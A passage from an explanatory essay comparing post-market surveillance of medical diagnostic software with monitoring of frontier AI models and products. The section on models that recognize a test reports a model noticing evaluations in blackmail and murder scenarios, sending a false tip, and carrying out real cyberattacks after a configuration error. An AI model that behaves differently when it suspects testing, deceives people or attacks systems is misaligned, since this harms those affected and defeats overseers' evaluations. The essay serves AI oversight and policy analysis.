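Measuring unaided skill is mainly a job for employers. A company could ask its programmers to work without a model for one day every three months and grade the results. Those four days are about 1.6% of a working year, and the programmers would still get some work done. But many companies have no comparable measurements from before the models arrived, so they could detect further decline but not skill already lost. Outages could provide some evidence because employees don't choose when they happen, just as the Polish doctors didn't choose when their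 software was on. However, an outage also disrupts work in other ways, so worse results that day would not necessarily mean people had lost skill.

### Models that recognize a test

Unlike an ECG program, which processes a test tracing the same way as a patient's, a language model may notice that a situation looks artificial and behave differently. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false tip, often remarked that it might be in a test when extreme scenarios gave it an opportunity for blackmail or attempted murder, according to Anthropic's system card (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic did not report the full results because it did not trust them to represent the model's behavior in real situations of that kind.

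A model may behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested. Medicine has a similar problem with doctors, who may read cases differently in a study than at work. Researchers addressed this by also studying ordinary clinics, and developers can likewise examine what models do in real use. That would not fully solve the problem if a model could also detect monitoring during real use.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. In the four hacking incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. This confusion may not fully explain the attacks. When Anthropic edited one record to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still attacked. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely when nobody has told the model to conduct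 a cyberattack.

### How far the comparison with medical devices goes

The best argument for device-style surveillance is that people use frontier models through products with specific purposes. Penda's tool checked patients' records, and Claude Code helps people write software. Each product has typical users and recognizable errors, even though the underlying model can do many other things. A regulator could require monitoring of only the most common high-stakes uses.

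Unlike makers of mammography software, developers can also log what their systems do, compare versions on huge numbers of requests, and withdraw a bad change within hours. Several of the failures at Anthropic were ordinary engineering problems. Staff tested a different version from the one customers had, and nobody connected a surge in complaints with a change made the same day. Better monitoring could have caught these problems without anyone defining what a general-purpose model is for.

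The best argument against the comparison is that most of the medical methods depend on an intended use, which determines which people belong in the test, which errors matter and what counts as the truth. Without an intended use, a sensitivity of 90% has no clear meaning. Monitoring the most common uses would also miss rare ones that could do much more harm. Some people try to get dangerous help from a language model, whereas patients do not try to trick an ECG machine. An agent can also act on many systems at once, so its errors could cause a disaster even if its average error rate is low. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can modify the model and run it where the developer cannot see any logs.

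Device-style monitoring could do harm if people took good results on a few listed tasks as proof that a model was safe in general. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that standards written today may be inadequate within a year.

The comparison with diagnostic software is convincing for ordinary errors in established products. It is less convincing for rare, deliberate or large-scale harm, which calls for outside testing and automated searches more than error rates. The hardest cases are products that one company builds on another's model. The model's developer cannot see what the product is for, and the company selling the product cannot see when the model or its servers change. Hospitals and device makers have the same problem, and a similar division of work seems sensible here. The company selling the product would define the errors and audit a sample of its output, while the developer would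 retest the model after every change and tell customers what had changed.
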